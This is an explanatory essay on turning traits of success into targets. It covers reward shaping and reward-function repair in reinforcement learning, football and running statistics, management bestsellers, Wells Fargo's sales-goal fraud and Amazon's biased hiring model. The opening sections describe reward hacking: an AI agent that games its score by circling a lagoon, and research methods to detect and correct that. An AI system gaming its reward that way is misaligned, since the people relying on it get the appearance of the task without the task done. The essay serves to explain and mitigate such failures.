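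The ideal potential for each situation is the best return the learner could get from there, because the learner would then need to look only one step ahead. Nobody knows this value in advance, but traits of good play can help estimate it. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where the learner has to reach the opposite corner and each move goes as intended about 80% of the time. They estimated the remaining steps by dividing the distance left by 0.8, and set the potential to the negative of that estimate. Learning was faster even when they halved this potential. In a harder version, the learner had to pick up four flags in order. If the whole trip takes about 40 steps, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag.

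Slater's mobility could be used in the same way. A program would gain points when its lead in mobility grew, lose them when it shrank, and get its main reward for winning. Turing's objection would then no longer apply to the best policy, which would still be the one that wins most often. Researchers have done something similar when training a simulated human body to run. They built the potential from the positions of body parts in videos of human runners, so the learner could use human running as a guide but could still run differently if that was faster.

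### What the guarantee leaves out

By the theorem, adding a potential doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward, even if that reward is bad. In CoastRunners the original reward was the game's score. Adding a potential for progress around the course would have led the boat along the course for a while, but circling in the lagoon would still have scored more. To fix this, OpenAI would have had to give the main reward for finishing the race and treat targets as potential, so that the boat lost the points it had gained by hitting a target whenever that target reappeared.

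A potential can also be useless or misleading. If it is based on a trait unrelated to success, a learner with unlimited practice will eventually ignore it, but a real learner has limited practice and may use most of it in the wrong part of the task.

Even a good potential may not help if its values are set at the wrong level. A learner estimates how much each action is worth, usually starting with the same estimate for every action, often zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on how the added rewards compare with these initial estimates and with the task's own rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the learner stands at a potential of 10, with 11 ahead of it and 9 behind. A step forward earns 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1, and a step back earns −1.9. Forward is the better choice, but the learner sees a loss after trying it once, so any untried action, still estimated at zero,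 looks better. If the designer subtracts 10 from every potential, the same two steps earn +0.9 and −0.9. Müller and Kudenko derive a shift of this kind, which preserves the designer's preferences between situations.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have rewarded the desired features directly, without the guarantee that potentials offer, and the evidence for potentials came mainly from small grids and simple machines. In the paper's own test, on a humanoid robot learning to run, potentials sped up learning only slightly. However, the results depended much less on the exact weights, which makes potentials easier to tune. This helps because designers usually set the weights by trial and error.

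### Extra rewards that worked

The extra rewards that sped up OpenAI's Dota 2 program, such as those for gold and kills, also had no such guarantee. A player can collect them thousands of times per game, so one might have expected the program to fail much as the boat in the lagoon did.

Two things seem to have kept the program from gathering gold for its own sake. Gold buys equipment that helps to win fights, so gathering it is a cause of success. The program also had an opponent, usually a copy of itself, and a team that only kept gathering gold would lose to a team that used its gold to attack. In the boat game, no opponent came into the lagoon to stop the boat.

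Having an opponent is not enough by itself, because two copies of a program could both earn high rewards by leaving each other alone. Berner and colleagues therefore subtracted the other team's average reward from each team's own, so two teams that gathered the same amount of gold earned nothing for it. Players also collect gold faster as they get stronger, so late in the game these rewards could have outweighed everything else. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. After half an hour, a kill earned about a fifth of what it had earned at the start.

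DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, was trained partly with a reward for imitating human players. In StarCraft, players build up an economy and an army, and their *build order*, the sequence of their first buildings and units, largely determines what they can do later. A program that experiments at random rarely finds a sensible build order, and by the time the benefits appear, it has made thousands of other choices. DeepMind took build orders from human games, gave the program one before a game, and sometimes rewarded it for following that order closely.

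This reward was hard to abuse because it measured how closely the program's build order matched one particular human game, and once the match was perfect there was nothing more to gain. A program rewarded for touching a ball can keep collecting the reward. The program also had to win to get its main reward, it didn't always receive the extra one, and a penalty kept its play close to that of a policy trained to imitate people. Versions trained without any human data were far weaker, but they also lacked the imitation training, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the build-order reward.

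Unlike most designers, both teams could measure the true objective exactly after every game, so a harmful reward would soon have shown up as lost games. They could also try again if a reward failed.

### Repairing a reward

Most designers who find their program going round in a lagoon edit the reward by hand and train again. OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the boat from circling. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, turned a similar idea into a method. They keep the designer's reward and add a correction g:

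repaired reward = original reward + g

At first g is zero everywhere. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Pair some of its runs with runs of a reference policy, which could be an older program or a few simple rules.
3. Ask a judge which run in each pair is better.
4. Adjust g so that the repaired reward agrees with the judge, and start again.

Suppose the boat's run in the lagoon scores 1,200 and a reference run that finishes the race scores 1,000, but the judge prefers the finishing run. Adding more than 200 points to the finishing run or taking more than 200 from the lagoon run would both match the judge's preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the method favour taking points away by penalising any correction to the run the judge preferred. They argue that most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too generous somewhere,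 and they cite a 2026 analysis by Shang and colleagues that also identifies overly generous rewards as the harmful kind of error. Adding points could also give the boat something new to collect repeatedly.

A second penalty discourages corrections to runs that the original reward already ranked correctly. The designer's reward may be wrong only for targets that reappear, in which case g has little to correct. Both penalties fade over the rounds, so the method can still recover if the original reward was wrong in some other way, such as being too low.

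The reference policy can be mediocre in this method because it only provides a contrast. For example, the judge can tell that a boat isn't racing by comparing it with one that races and finishes last. Penalties that keep a learner close to its reference policy, however, need that policy to be good.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks known to provoke reward hacking. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. One alternative also learned a correction to the designer's reward, but in the standard way, without the two penalties or the special choice of pairs. Cao and colleagues had independently used that simpler version in 2025 and found that it helped robots handle objects. This version did less well than the full method on the reward-hacking tasks, where the original reward led to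 very poor behaviour.

The judge in these experiments was a program that had access to the true objective and made only random mistakes. A person comparing two runs of a pandemic simulator might not notice which policy was better, or might consistently prefer the wrong one, and the correction would then reproduce that mistake. The method should work best where failures are easy to see, such as a burning boat going round in circles.

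## What went wrong when the statistics of winning teams and athletes became instructions?

A mistaken instruction can last for years in football, because a coach gets only a few dozen matches a season and luck decides many of them. The makers of game programs could test a reward by playing thousands of games.

The best-known argument about this concerns Charles Reep, a Royal Air Force accountant who began recording every action in football matches in 1950. *The Long and Direct Road* (Lyons, 1997), a profile that Reep helped revise, reports that he had recorded 2,194 matches by 1996. He called some figures "near constants" because they barely changed from season to season. A goal took about ten shots. Half of all goals came from moves of no more than one pass, and 80% came from moves of three passes or fewer. Reep and the statistician Bernard Benjamin published data on passing moves in 1968,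 and supporters of the long-ball style used the figures to defend sending the ball forward early instead of working it upfield with short passes.

Reep also had a formula for winning. He called a long ball into the area within about 30 metres of the goal a "reacher", and related goals to reachers roughly like this:

goals per match = reachers per match / (reachers per shot × shots per goal)

If a team needs eight reachers for a shot and ten shots for a goal, then 80 reachers bring one goal and 160 should bring two. This is just arithmetic for matches already played. As an instruction, it assumes that both ratios stay the same when the team doubles its reachers. But a team told to hit more long balls will hit some that its players would otherwise have thought hopeless, and its opponents can prepare for the long balls.

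### How many moves were short?

The usual criticism of Reep is simpler. The football writer Jonathan Wilson, quoted in Get Goalside's *Analytics is older than you think* (2021), pointed out that moves of three passes or fewer made up 91.5% of all moves in Reep's figures but only about 80% of goals. Suppose that 1,000 moves produce ten goals:

| Length of move | Moves | Goals | Goals per 1,000 moves |
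|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes or fewer | 915 | 8 | 8.7 |
| Four passes or more | 85 | 2 | 23.5 |

Most goals came from short moves because most moves were short. A long move was about 2.7 times as likely as a short one to end in a goal.

In 2005 Mike Hughes and Ian Franks did the same kind of division with data from World Cup matches. Longer moves produced more goals per possession and more shots, but among unsuccessful teams neither long nor short moves had a clear advantage. Later counts from league matches mostly agree. *Passing and goal scoring characteristics in Australian A-League football* covers 36,297 possessions and reports 13 goals per 1,000 for moves of five or more passes, against 6 for shorter ones. The gap was smaller in the American league, where Laidig counted 264,862 possessions in *Reep Revisited*. Possessions with three passes or fewer made up 52% of the total and produced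 just over 48% of the goals.

Where a team wins the ball confounds the relationship between passes and scoring, because a team that wins it near the opponents' goal needs few passes and has a good chance of scoring. Laidig therefore compared possessions that began in the same place. When a team started in its own penalty area, it scored from 0.4% of two-pass moves and about 2% of moves with nine or ten passes. When it started just inside the attacking third, the number of passes made no visible difference.

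### What defenders of the long ball can still say

None of this proves that a team should pass more. Richard Pollard, who worked with Reep, explains why in *Invalid Interpretation of Passing Sequence Data to Assess Team Performance in Football* (2019). The length of a move is partly a result of how well it went. A team that tries to build a long move usually loses the ball early, so its failed attempt appears in the statistics as a short move. At the World Cups that Hughes and Franks studied, most teams were trying to keep possession, but fewer than a fifth of their moves reached five passes.

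A made-up example shows how this can mislead. A direct team has 1,000 possessions, all short, and scores 12 goals. A patient team also has 1,000 possessions, but it loses the ball early in 800 of them and scores 10 goals from the other 200. An analyst who pools the two teams finds 12 goals from 1,800 short moves (6.7 per 1,000) and 10 goals from 200 long moves (50 per 1,000). Long moves look more than seven times as good, although the patient team scored fewer goals. Dividing by the number of moves corrects the base rate, but survivorship bias remains because the patient team's 800 early losses are counted as short moves.

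To compare the styles, an analyst has to count what teams attempted. Pollard and Reep did something close to this in 1997 with a measure called *yield*, the goals a team can expect to score from 1,000 actions minus the goals it can expect to concede. Approaching the attacking third with a long forward pass yielded 23.1, compared with 11.1 for using only short passes. Pollard also cites a study by Tenga and colleagues in which counterattacks were twice as effective as elaborate attacks.

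These comparisons are also confounded, because players choose a long pass when they see an opening. In Tenga's work, direct play did better when the defence was out of position. Players told to play directly against a defence that is in position would copy the pass without the opening that made it work.

Recent evidence suggests that direct play and long moves are each better at a different stage of an attack. Taha and Orlov (2025), in *More direct attacks increase likelihood of goals*, examined 22,661 possessions from the men's World Cups of 2018 and 2022. They measured directness as the distance the ball travelled towards the goal divided by the total distance it travelled. Among the 2,878 possessions that ended in a shot, the more direct ones were more likely to bring a goal. They estimated that raising directness from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies the odds of a goal by about 1.5, though the model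 explained only 2% of the variation. Directness alone had no clear effect on whether a team got a shot, and moves that were both direct and fast tended to produce fewer shots. Hughes and Franks had similarly found that long moves gave more shots per possession, while direct play gave more goals per shot.

The number of passes may also be too crude a trait. Taha and Ali (2023), in *Greater numbers of passes and shorter possession durations result in increased likelihood*, looked at possessions that the French, German and Spanish men's teams started in their own defensive zone at World Cups between 2010 and 2018. Goals were more likely when a team made more passes in less time, so a coach who asked only for more passes could easily get slow ones.

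### Did Reep ruin English football?

Paine, in *How One Man's Bad Math Helped Ruin Decades Of English Soccer*, traces the influence of Reep's ideas to Wimbledon's success in the 1980s, and then to the England manager Graham Taylor and Charles Hughes, the Football Association's director of coaching. According to Get Goalside, this overstates Reep's influence. Stan Cullis, who managed Wolverhampton Wanderers when Reep worked there in the 1950s, already believed in the long ball. English clubs also knew that possession football could win, because Liverpool kept winning titles with it. Reep seems mainly to have given coaches numbers to support what they already wanted to do.

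It is also disputed whether Reep made the base-rate error at all. Pollard says Reep's style came from studying what happened before and after each action, and had nothing to do with the length of moves. That is probably too generous, because Reep used the share of goals from short moves to argue against "Continental" football in magazine articles in the early 1960s, and Lyons lists the 80% figure among the data that shaped his system.

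Even a perfect analysis of Reep's records would have revealed little about later football. López Peña (2014) reports in *A Markovian model for association football possession and its outcomes* that only 17 of about 30,000 possessions in one part of Reep's data had nine or more passes. Many teams now regularly make 20 passes in a possession. Reep's reference policy was English football in the 1950s and 1960s, which rarely included the style he argued against.

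Coaches have since copied the opposite trait, frequent passing, from Pep Guardiola's winning teams. McDowell (2026) examined 240 Premier League team-seasons and found a correlation of about 0.75 between a club's total passes and its expected goals, a measure of how good its chances were. He concluded that the style works only to some extent, and not well enough to justify how widely clubs have adopted it. Player quality is a likely confounder, because better players both keep the ball and create chances. By López Peña's estimates, Swansea were as likely in 2012–13 as the champions, Manchester United, to keep the ball from one action to the next (79.4%), but finished ninth. Wigan, at 78.3%, finished eighteenth.

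The link between possession and winning also reversed between two World Cups, which makes possession a poor trait to reward at either. FIFA's *Possession analysis* found that more possession was associated with success at the 2023 Women's World Cup. At the men's tournament in Qatar, the most successful group of teams had 15% to 30% less possession than their opponents.

### Teams that run because they are winning

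American football offers a clearer case of success producing the trait. A team can move the ball by running with it or throwing it, and the team that gains more ground by running usually wins. Football Perspective's *winning the rushing battle and winning the game* reports that this happened in 72.9% of games since 1950. Coaches and commentators used to conclude that a team should "establish the run" early, citing a team's record of, say, ten wins and one loss when it ran 30 or more times.

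Neil (2012) credits the analyst Aaron Schatz with pointing out that winning leads football teams to run more, not the other way around. An incomplete pass stops the clock and an ordinary running play doesn't, so a team that is ahead runs to use up the remaining time, while its opponent has to throw to catch up. According to the NFL's own analysis, trailing teams throw on close to 90% of first downs late in games, while leading teams mostly run.

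Suppose two teams have 60 plays each and both run on 18 of the first 45. One then takes the lead through a lucky bounce. In the last 15 plays, the leader runs 12 times and the other team 3 times. The winner finishes with 30 runs and the loser with 21. If every game went like this, teams that ran 30 times would never lose, even though running had no effect on the result.

One way to separate the two is to look only at play before either team had a lead to protect. Shea and Quenzel, whose work Bates College describes, collected 429 professional games from 1994 to 2012 that were tied at half-time, and tested which first-half statistics predicted the winner. They found that running for its own sake did not maximise a team's chances. Using tied games removes most of the problem but adds a mild selection effect, because a team that ran well and was still only level must have done something else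 badly.

*Footballonomics* (2016), unlike some other tests, found no reverse causation in seven years of professional games. If winning caused the running, winners should pass less and run more as the game goes on, but the ratio of passes to runs stayed stable after the first quarter for winners and losers alike. This result is hard to reconcile with the league's own figures, possibly because the test grouped teams by who eventually won, and the eventual winner is often behind for part of the game.

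In college football, *Partially Constrained Group Variable Selection to Adjust for Complementary Unit Performance* (2022) found that kick returns were among the statistics of one half of a team that are associated with points scored or conceded by the other half. A team gets a kick to return after its opponents score, so a coach who thought the returns caused those points would tell his players to stop returning kicks.

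Analysts increasingly say that professional football teams should pass more, which is also a causal claim based on records of coaches' choices. Lopez (2019), in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*, warns that nobody can be certain of it without accounting for everything that affects the choice of play. Comparing plays from similar situations helps, but traditional data leave out many of these factors.

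### Why runners' strengths seem to conflict

Studying only the best athletes causes a different problem. Performance in distance running depends heavily on maximal oxygen uptake, the most oxygen a runner's body can use, and running economy, the oxygen a runner needs at a given speed (less is better). Among highly trained runners, those with higher uptake tend to have worse economy, and some researchers have suggested that the two strengths are incompatible.

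Borgen, in *Running performance, V̇O2max, and running economy*, argues that much or all of this conflict comes from collider bias, the false link that selection creates between two traits. A man with mediocre economy who still runs a marathon in under two and a quarter hours almost certainly has exceptional uptake. Without it, he would not be in the sample. Suppose that uptake and economy are unrelated among runners in general. Among runners of the same standard, the false link between them is then

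−γπδ² / (1 − π²δ²)

Here π is the correlation between uptake and race time, γ is the correlation between oxygen cost and race time, and δ is the correlation between race time and belonging to the elite. With π = −0.6, γ = 0.6 and δ = −0.7, the result is 0.21. Higher uptake then appears to go with a higher oxygen cost, although neither affects the other. A coach who took this for cause and effect might try to protect his runners' economy by cutting the training that raises uptake.

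Selecting people by uptake alone would not cause this. Among everyone above a given uptake, fast or slow, the two traits would still be unrelated.

Elite samples also make each trait look less important for winning. In one group of well-trained but non-elite runners, oxygen uptake explained about 90% of the variation in ten-mile times, but several studies of elite runners found no correlation. Everyone in an elite group already has high uptake, so it varies too little to explain much of the difference in their times. Neither result shows what would happen if a runner's uptake rose. Borgen also cites a study of previously inactive people in which uptake and performance were correlated, but raising their uptake did not make them race better.

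### Were the best adults ordinary children?

A current dispute about talent development concerns a similar question. Academies and conservatories usually pick the best children and have them practise one thing intensively. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers. Compared with people just below their level, the very best had practised their own discipline less and other disciplines more when young, and had progressed more slowly. Across the highest adult levels, peak performance was negatively correlated with early performance.

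The review suggests several explanations. Trying several disciplines may help people find the one that suits them, or make them better at learning. It may also protect them from injury and burnout.

Michel Nivard replied that the negative correlation is a mechanical result of selection. In a passage quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*, he argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the whole population, and that "conditioning on elite status reverses the association". Güllich and colleagues don't dispute the positive relation, and report in their own review that early success and more practice generally predict better later results among young and less accomplished performers. They interpret the different pattern among the very best as a sign that those performers develop differently, whereas Nivard attributes it to who is in the sample.

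Whether selection can reverse the correlation between junior and adult performance depends on how people got into the elite. If better adults had on average been better juniors at every level, removing everyone below some adult standard would leave that pattern intact above it. The correlation would probably weaken, like the one between uptake and race times, but it would not turn negative. A reversal would require another factor, such as early success also helping people stay in the elite.

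Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 young athletes are junior champions. Later, 50 of the champions (5%) and 90 of the others (1%) become world-class, while another 200 champions (20%) and 450 others (5%) reach the level just below. Former champions then make up 36% of the world-class group and 31% of the group below, so early success still looks like an advantage. Now suppose federations keep funding former champions, while two-thirds of the others at the lower level quit for lack of money. Only 150 of those 450 remain, so former champions make up 57% of the lower group but still 36% of the world-class group. Among the elite, early success now appears to hold people back, although a junior champion was five times as likely as anyone else to become world-class.

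Many of the datasets that Güllich and colleagues used cover everyone in a group, such as all the Nobel laureates or Olympians of a given period, so the researchers' choice of cases can't have created the pattern in those datasets. But selection that happened years earlier, when some people got funding and others left, could still have created it.

The review's other main finding is that international-level junior and senior athletes are nearly 90% different people, with only about 12% of the combined group reaching that level at both ages. Of the juniors, 82% never reach it as adults, and 72% of the seniors had not reached it as juniors. As with Reep's short passing moves, these figures are easy to misread without a base rate. The other 18% of international juniors did become international seniors, which must be many times the rate among all young athletes. Most top adults were not top juniors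 mainly because top juniors are so rare.

To settle the argument about selection, researchers would need to follow whole cohorts from childhood, including those who gave up, and record early results and practice as they happened. They could then check whether early stars are less likely to become world-class than otherwise similar children, or only seem so when the sample is limited to athletes who succeeded. Even a real negative link would not show that children should specialise later, since children who try several sports may differ in other ways. An academy with more good applicants than places could test whether specialising later helps by assigning some applicants by lottery to a programme with several sports and others to one with a single sport.

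### A statistic that was worth buying

In baseball, one trait of winning teams was a good guide. *On-base percentage* is roughly the share of a batter's turns in which he reaches base, either by a hit or by a walk, which he gets when the pitcher throws too many bad balls. Many clubs used to pay more attention to powerful hitting. Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball* (2003) describes how the Oakland Athletics won many games on a small budget, partly by hiring players who were good at reaching base, a skill other clubs undervalued.

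The economists Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer tested this story in 2006. They related teams' winning percentages from 1999 to 2003 to on-base percentage and to slugging percentage, which gives more credit for hits that take the batter further. A point of on-base percentage was worth more than twice as much to a team's winning percentage as a point of slugging. Yet in the years before the book, teams paid players more for slugging. In 2004, the year after it came out, the salary premium for on-base percentage jumped above the premium for slugging.

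The statistic worked partly because reaching base helps to cause runs. A team normally bats until it has made 27 outs, and a batter who reaches base hasn't made one. Ignoring runners who are put out later, a team whose batters reach base 32% of the time sends about 40 of them to the plate in a game. At 35%, it sends between 41 and 42, and the extra batters come up with more teammates already on base. The statistic also includes its own base rate because it divides successes by all attempts, whereas Reep's 80% left the attempts out.

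On-base percentage is also fairly hard to game. If a batter stopped swinging in the hope of a walk, pitchers would soon throw him strikes. According to Lewis, Oakland did press the young hitters in its lower teams to draw more walks. But it also used the statistic to hire players who already reached base often, and hiring a player doesn't change how he bats. For those players, the old relationship between reaching base and winning had a good chance of holding. After 2003, players who reached base often still helped a team win, but Oakland could no longer hire them at a discount.

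## What happens when companies turn the traits of their best firms, customers and staff into targets?

Companies usually get more of the trait, but much less of the success that used to go with it. Oakland mostly hired players who already reached base often, whereas companies more often demand a trait from people who don't have it yet, or adopt one themselves after reading about a firm that did well.

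### Excellent companies

*In Search of Excellence* (1982), a bestseller by the management consultants Tom Peters and Robert Waterman, began with 62 companies that businessmen, consultants, journalists and academics considered innovative and excellent. Peters and Waterman screened them on six measures of growth and profitability from 1961 to 1980 and kept 43. They then used press accounts, archives and interviews to identify eight traits the companies seemed to share, such as "a bias for action" and staying close to the customer. They studied no unsuccessful companies, so they couldn't know how many of those had the traits too.

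Clayman (1987), in an article also called *In Search of Excellence*, followed 29 of the companies for five more years. She compared them with 39 "unexcellent" companies that had ranked in the bottom third on all six measures.

| Average | Excellent, 1976–80 | Excellent, 1981–85 | Unexcellent, 1976–80 | Unexcellent, 1981–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly asset growth | 21.8% | 10.7% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
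| Return on total capital | 16.0% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| Return on sales | 8.6% | 6.4% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Market value divided by book value | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The excellent companies declined on every measure but stayed far ahead. Firms picked for extreme results have usually had some luck, so Kelley's equation predicts a decline like this even if the eight traits do cause success.

In Clayman's study, the excellent companies' shares beat the S&P 500 index by 1.1% a year, while the unexcellent companies' shares beat it by 12.4%. The weak businesses mostly didn't recover, so their shares did well mainly because investors had valued them too low. Clayman also chose the weak group from companies still in the index at the end of the period, which left out any that had gone bankrupt. *Excellence Revisited* (Clayman, 1994) found, however, that the good companies' shares did better between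 1988 and 1992, even though their finances again got worse and the poor companies' finances again got better.

McKinsey's *What happened to the world’s “greatest” companies?* followed the firms in three bestsellers for 15 to 20 years after publication. Together they beat the index by 1.7%, apparently per year, but almost all of that margin came from Wal-Mart, Intel and Philip Morris.

### The halo effect

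The traits may also have been wrong. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, argues that books like this suffer from the *halo effect*, the tendency to judge particular qualities from an overall impression. When a company makes a lot of money, people say it has a visionary leader, a strong culture and a close relationship with its customers. When profits fall, they call the same company arrogant or complacent. In the late 1990s journalists praised the network equipment maker Cisco for its customer focus and its skill at acquisitions. After the technology bubble burst they criticised it for both, although by Rosenzweig's account it hadn't changed much.

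In an experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw told some groups that they had performed well on a task and others that they had performed badly, when all had done about equally well. Members told they had done well remembered their group as more cohesive, more open to change and better at communicating than members told they had done badly.

This is a more extreme form of success producing the trait. Pupils with good marks do lend out more homework, but a profitable company may have a culture no stronger than its rivals'. People may describe its culture as strong only because the company is successful, and a manager who copied it would then be trying to copy a strength the company never had.

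Jim Collins's *Good to Great* (2001) used a better design. Collins searched 1,435 large American companies for those whose shares had performed about average for 15 years and then far above average for another 15. He found eleven and matched each with a similar company in the same industry that had not improved in this way. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Good to Great and the Social Sectors* praises the comparison group and explicit criteria as a refreshing contrast with typical management books. Collins concluded that the great companies had humble but determined leaders, hired the right people before choosing a direction, and concentrated on one thing.

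A comparison group rules out traits that everybody has, like toothbrushing, but it doesn't remove the halo effect. Collins's team relied heavily on some 6,000 articles and on interviews with managers who knew how things had turned out. Reading more articles wouldn't have helped, because the errors all lean the same way. Rosenzweig accepts that some of the evidence was safe, such as how often top managers left and how many shares the board owned, because those facts are on public record.

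### How many great companies would chance produce?

Two papers in 2008 checked how Collins's eleven companies had done since. According to Wake Forest University's *Babcock professors scrutinize methodology in best-selling business book*, Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt found that only one of the eleven still had superior share performance by Collins's own measure, and none did after an adjustment for risk. They also objected that Collins had picked the starting month of each company's rise after seeing the data. In the other paper, according to the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh, Bruce Niendorf and Kristine Beck found that the companies' long-term share returns did not differ significantly from the S&P 500 average. They also found that the companies ranked 202nd on average in the 2006 Fortune 500, but this is weak evidence because Fortune ranks companies by revenue.

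Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed asked how many companies would look outstanding if success were random. A blog post, *Lucky or Good?* (2010), describes an early version of their work. Of 865 companies with at least 11 years of data, 45 reached the top tenth in five or more years. When the researchers simulated random success, about 37 did. A book about those 45 companies might therefore describe about 37 lucky ones and eight good ones, with no way to tell them apart. Even the extra eight could be luck, since a process that averages 37 will produce 45 or more about one time in ten.

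The published version, *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012), modelled luck more realistically. In its model, a company's rank next year depends on its rank this year, with the same odds for every company at that rank, so good years tend to follow good years even though no company is permanently better than another. There were more long-term winners among real companies than this model would produce, so some companies probably are better, but chance alone also produced enough winners to fool many observers. In Deloitte's *You should be so lucky*, Raynor says that fewer than 350 of more than 25,000 companies had records distinguishable from luck, and that a company needs at least ten years in the top tenth to stand out. Collins's 15-year period may not rule out luck, because a few exceptional years can produce most of a 15-year share return.

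### Collins's defence

Collins (2009) replied in *How the Mighty Fall* that a company's later decline doesn't invalidate the lessons from studying it at its best. Raynor agrees in Fortune's *Spotting the hogwash in business advice books* (2013). He rejects as nonsense the idea that only a permanently excellent company can teach anything, and notes that the sprinter Usain Bolt probably won't be winning Olympic gold medals late in life either. In *What About Luck?*, Collins says that good and bad luck seemed to be spread about evenly between the great companies and the comparison companies, but adds that his team hadn't studied luck as rigorously as other factors.

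His point about decline is fair, and Rosenzweig also says some regression was to be expected. But according to a review in strategy+business, Collins says his research set out to explain why companies become great, not to predict which would stay great. A manager who adopts the principles needs to predict how likely her company is to succeed if she makes it humble and focused, which is P(success | do(principles)).

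The follow-up studies don't answer that question either. They tracked the original companies, and nobody compared firms that adopted the principles with similar firms that didn't. So the critics have shown that the books offer little evidence for their advice, not that the advice is bad. *In Search of Excellence Ten Years Later* is more favourable. It compared 19 excellent manufacturers with 50 others and found that the two groups differed on 22 measures of the eight traits. The excellent firms also had higher and steadier returns, but this is still a correlation.

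Even a trait that causes success may stop giving a company an advantage once its competitors have it. Rosenzweig notes that the retailer Kmart improved its stock control, purchasing and logistics in the 1990s, but Wal-Mart and Target improved theirs faster, and Kmart went bankrupt in 2002.

Warning readers that success stories are biased examples may not help much. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), participants saw successful companies whose founders had either all graduated from college or all dropped out. They recognised the bias, but the examples still influenced their bets on a new company.

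### Eight accounts for one customer

The bank Wells Fargo, one of Collins's eleven great companies, paid close attention to one trait of its best customers, the number of products each household held. Someone who keeps a current account, a savings account, a credit card and a mortgage at one bank probably trusts it and is unlikely to leave. Wells Fargo told investors that it sold customers only what they needed, and cited the steady growth in products per household, its *cross-sell metric*, as proof that this approach was working.

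The bank later admitted, in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, that managers had turned the trait into sales goals and raised them nearly every year until 2013. By about 2010, many people in the bank thought the goals were far too high to meet by selling only products that customers wanted. Staff who missed them feared losing their jobs, and some executives' pay depended partly on growth in the metric.

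Thousands of employees responded by faking sales, which they called "gaming". They forged signatures and opened accounts without asking the customer. The bank had conditions that were supposed to show a sale was real, but employees learned to fake those too:

- A new account counted only once it had money in it, so they moved money there from the customer's other accounts.
- A bill-payment service counted only after a payment, so they talked customers into making a token one.
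- An online banking profile required an activated debit card, so they made up a PIN.

Some also replaced customers' phone numbers and email addresses with false ones, partly so that the bank's satisfaction surveys wouldn't reach them.

The false accounts then made the goals harder to meet, because managers set each year's goal as growth over a total that included them. In 2013 the metric rose by 0.11 products per household and the bank announced a record. But 0.04 of the increase came from counting an extra kind of product, and the rest came from accounts that nobody had used for at least a year. Executives later developed a version of the metric that counted only products in use, but didn't publish it, partly because they feared questions about past sales.

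The bank admitted to opening millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products between 2002 and 2016. In September 2016 regulators cited estimates of about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised, and a wider review the next year raised the estimated total to about 3.5 million. The bank paid $185 million in settlements in 2016 and, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General, $3 billion in 2020 to end criminal and civil investigations, including $500 million for investors. It had dismissed more than 5,300 employees between 2011 and 2016, and almost all the people who lost their jobs or resigned worked in branches.

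In charges it brought in 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, said that the pressure to meet its sales goals had also brought in more legitimate sales than would otherwise have been possible, and that the business had been highly profitable. For years, a manager who looked only at profit would have seen no reason to drop the goals.

### Selling and listening

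Forging a signature raises the measure without helping anyone, so Baker's point about distortion explains the false accounts, but not why an honest banker might also serve customers worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the second problem in 1991 with their *multitask model*, in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

Suppose a banker divides his effort between selling, which the bank can count, and listening to what customers need, which it can't. If the bank pays a bonus b for each unit of selling, the best bonus is

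b = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²c)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the bank of one more unit of selling and one more unit of listening, and k is how much listening the banker gives up for each extra unit of selling. The denominator lowers the bonus when sales depend on chance. In it, r is the banker's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the sales figures, and c is how much the bonus must rise to get one more unit of selling.

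Suppose an extra hour of selling is worth $60 to the bank, an extra hour of listening is worth $100, and chance plays no part. If selling doesn't take time away from listening, the best bonus for selling is $60 an hour. If each extra hour of selling takes half an hour away from listening, the best bonus is $60 − $50 = $10. If it takes away 36 minutes, which are worth $60, the best bonus is zero, even though the bank can measure sales perfectly.

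Holmström and Milgrom also describe a case in which any bonus at all does harm. Suppose the banker will work 40 hours for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he spends 20 hours on each task, as his manager asks. If the value to the bank is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, his work is worth 20 × 20 = 400. Once selling earns even a small bonus, he spends all 40 hours on it, and his work is worth 40 × 0 = 0. This helps explain why so many employers pay fixed salaries for jobs with important parts they can't measure. Wells Fargo dropped its product sales goals for branch staff in 2016.

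A bank could instead try to measure the neglected task. In 2012 a senior Wells Fargo employee suggested ending bonuses for accounts that never held money and cards that nobody used. That would have reduced the laziest kinds of gaming, but judging by the token payments, employees would probably have found ways round it.

### Hiring more people like the best staff

Employers can also use the traits of good staff to choose new staff. This avoids some of the trouble, as it did for Oakland, but the traits may reflect who the employer hired in the past.

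Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Its engineers had trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and favoured verbs such as "executed" that were more common on male engineers' CVs. Amazon removed the terms it had found but couldn't be sure that the program wouldn't use others, and closed the project by early 2017. The company said its recruiters had never used the program to evaluate candidates.

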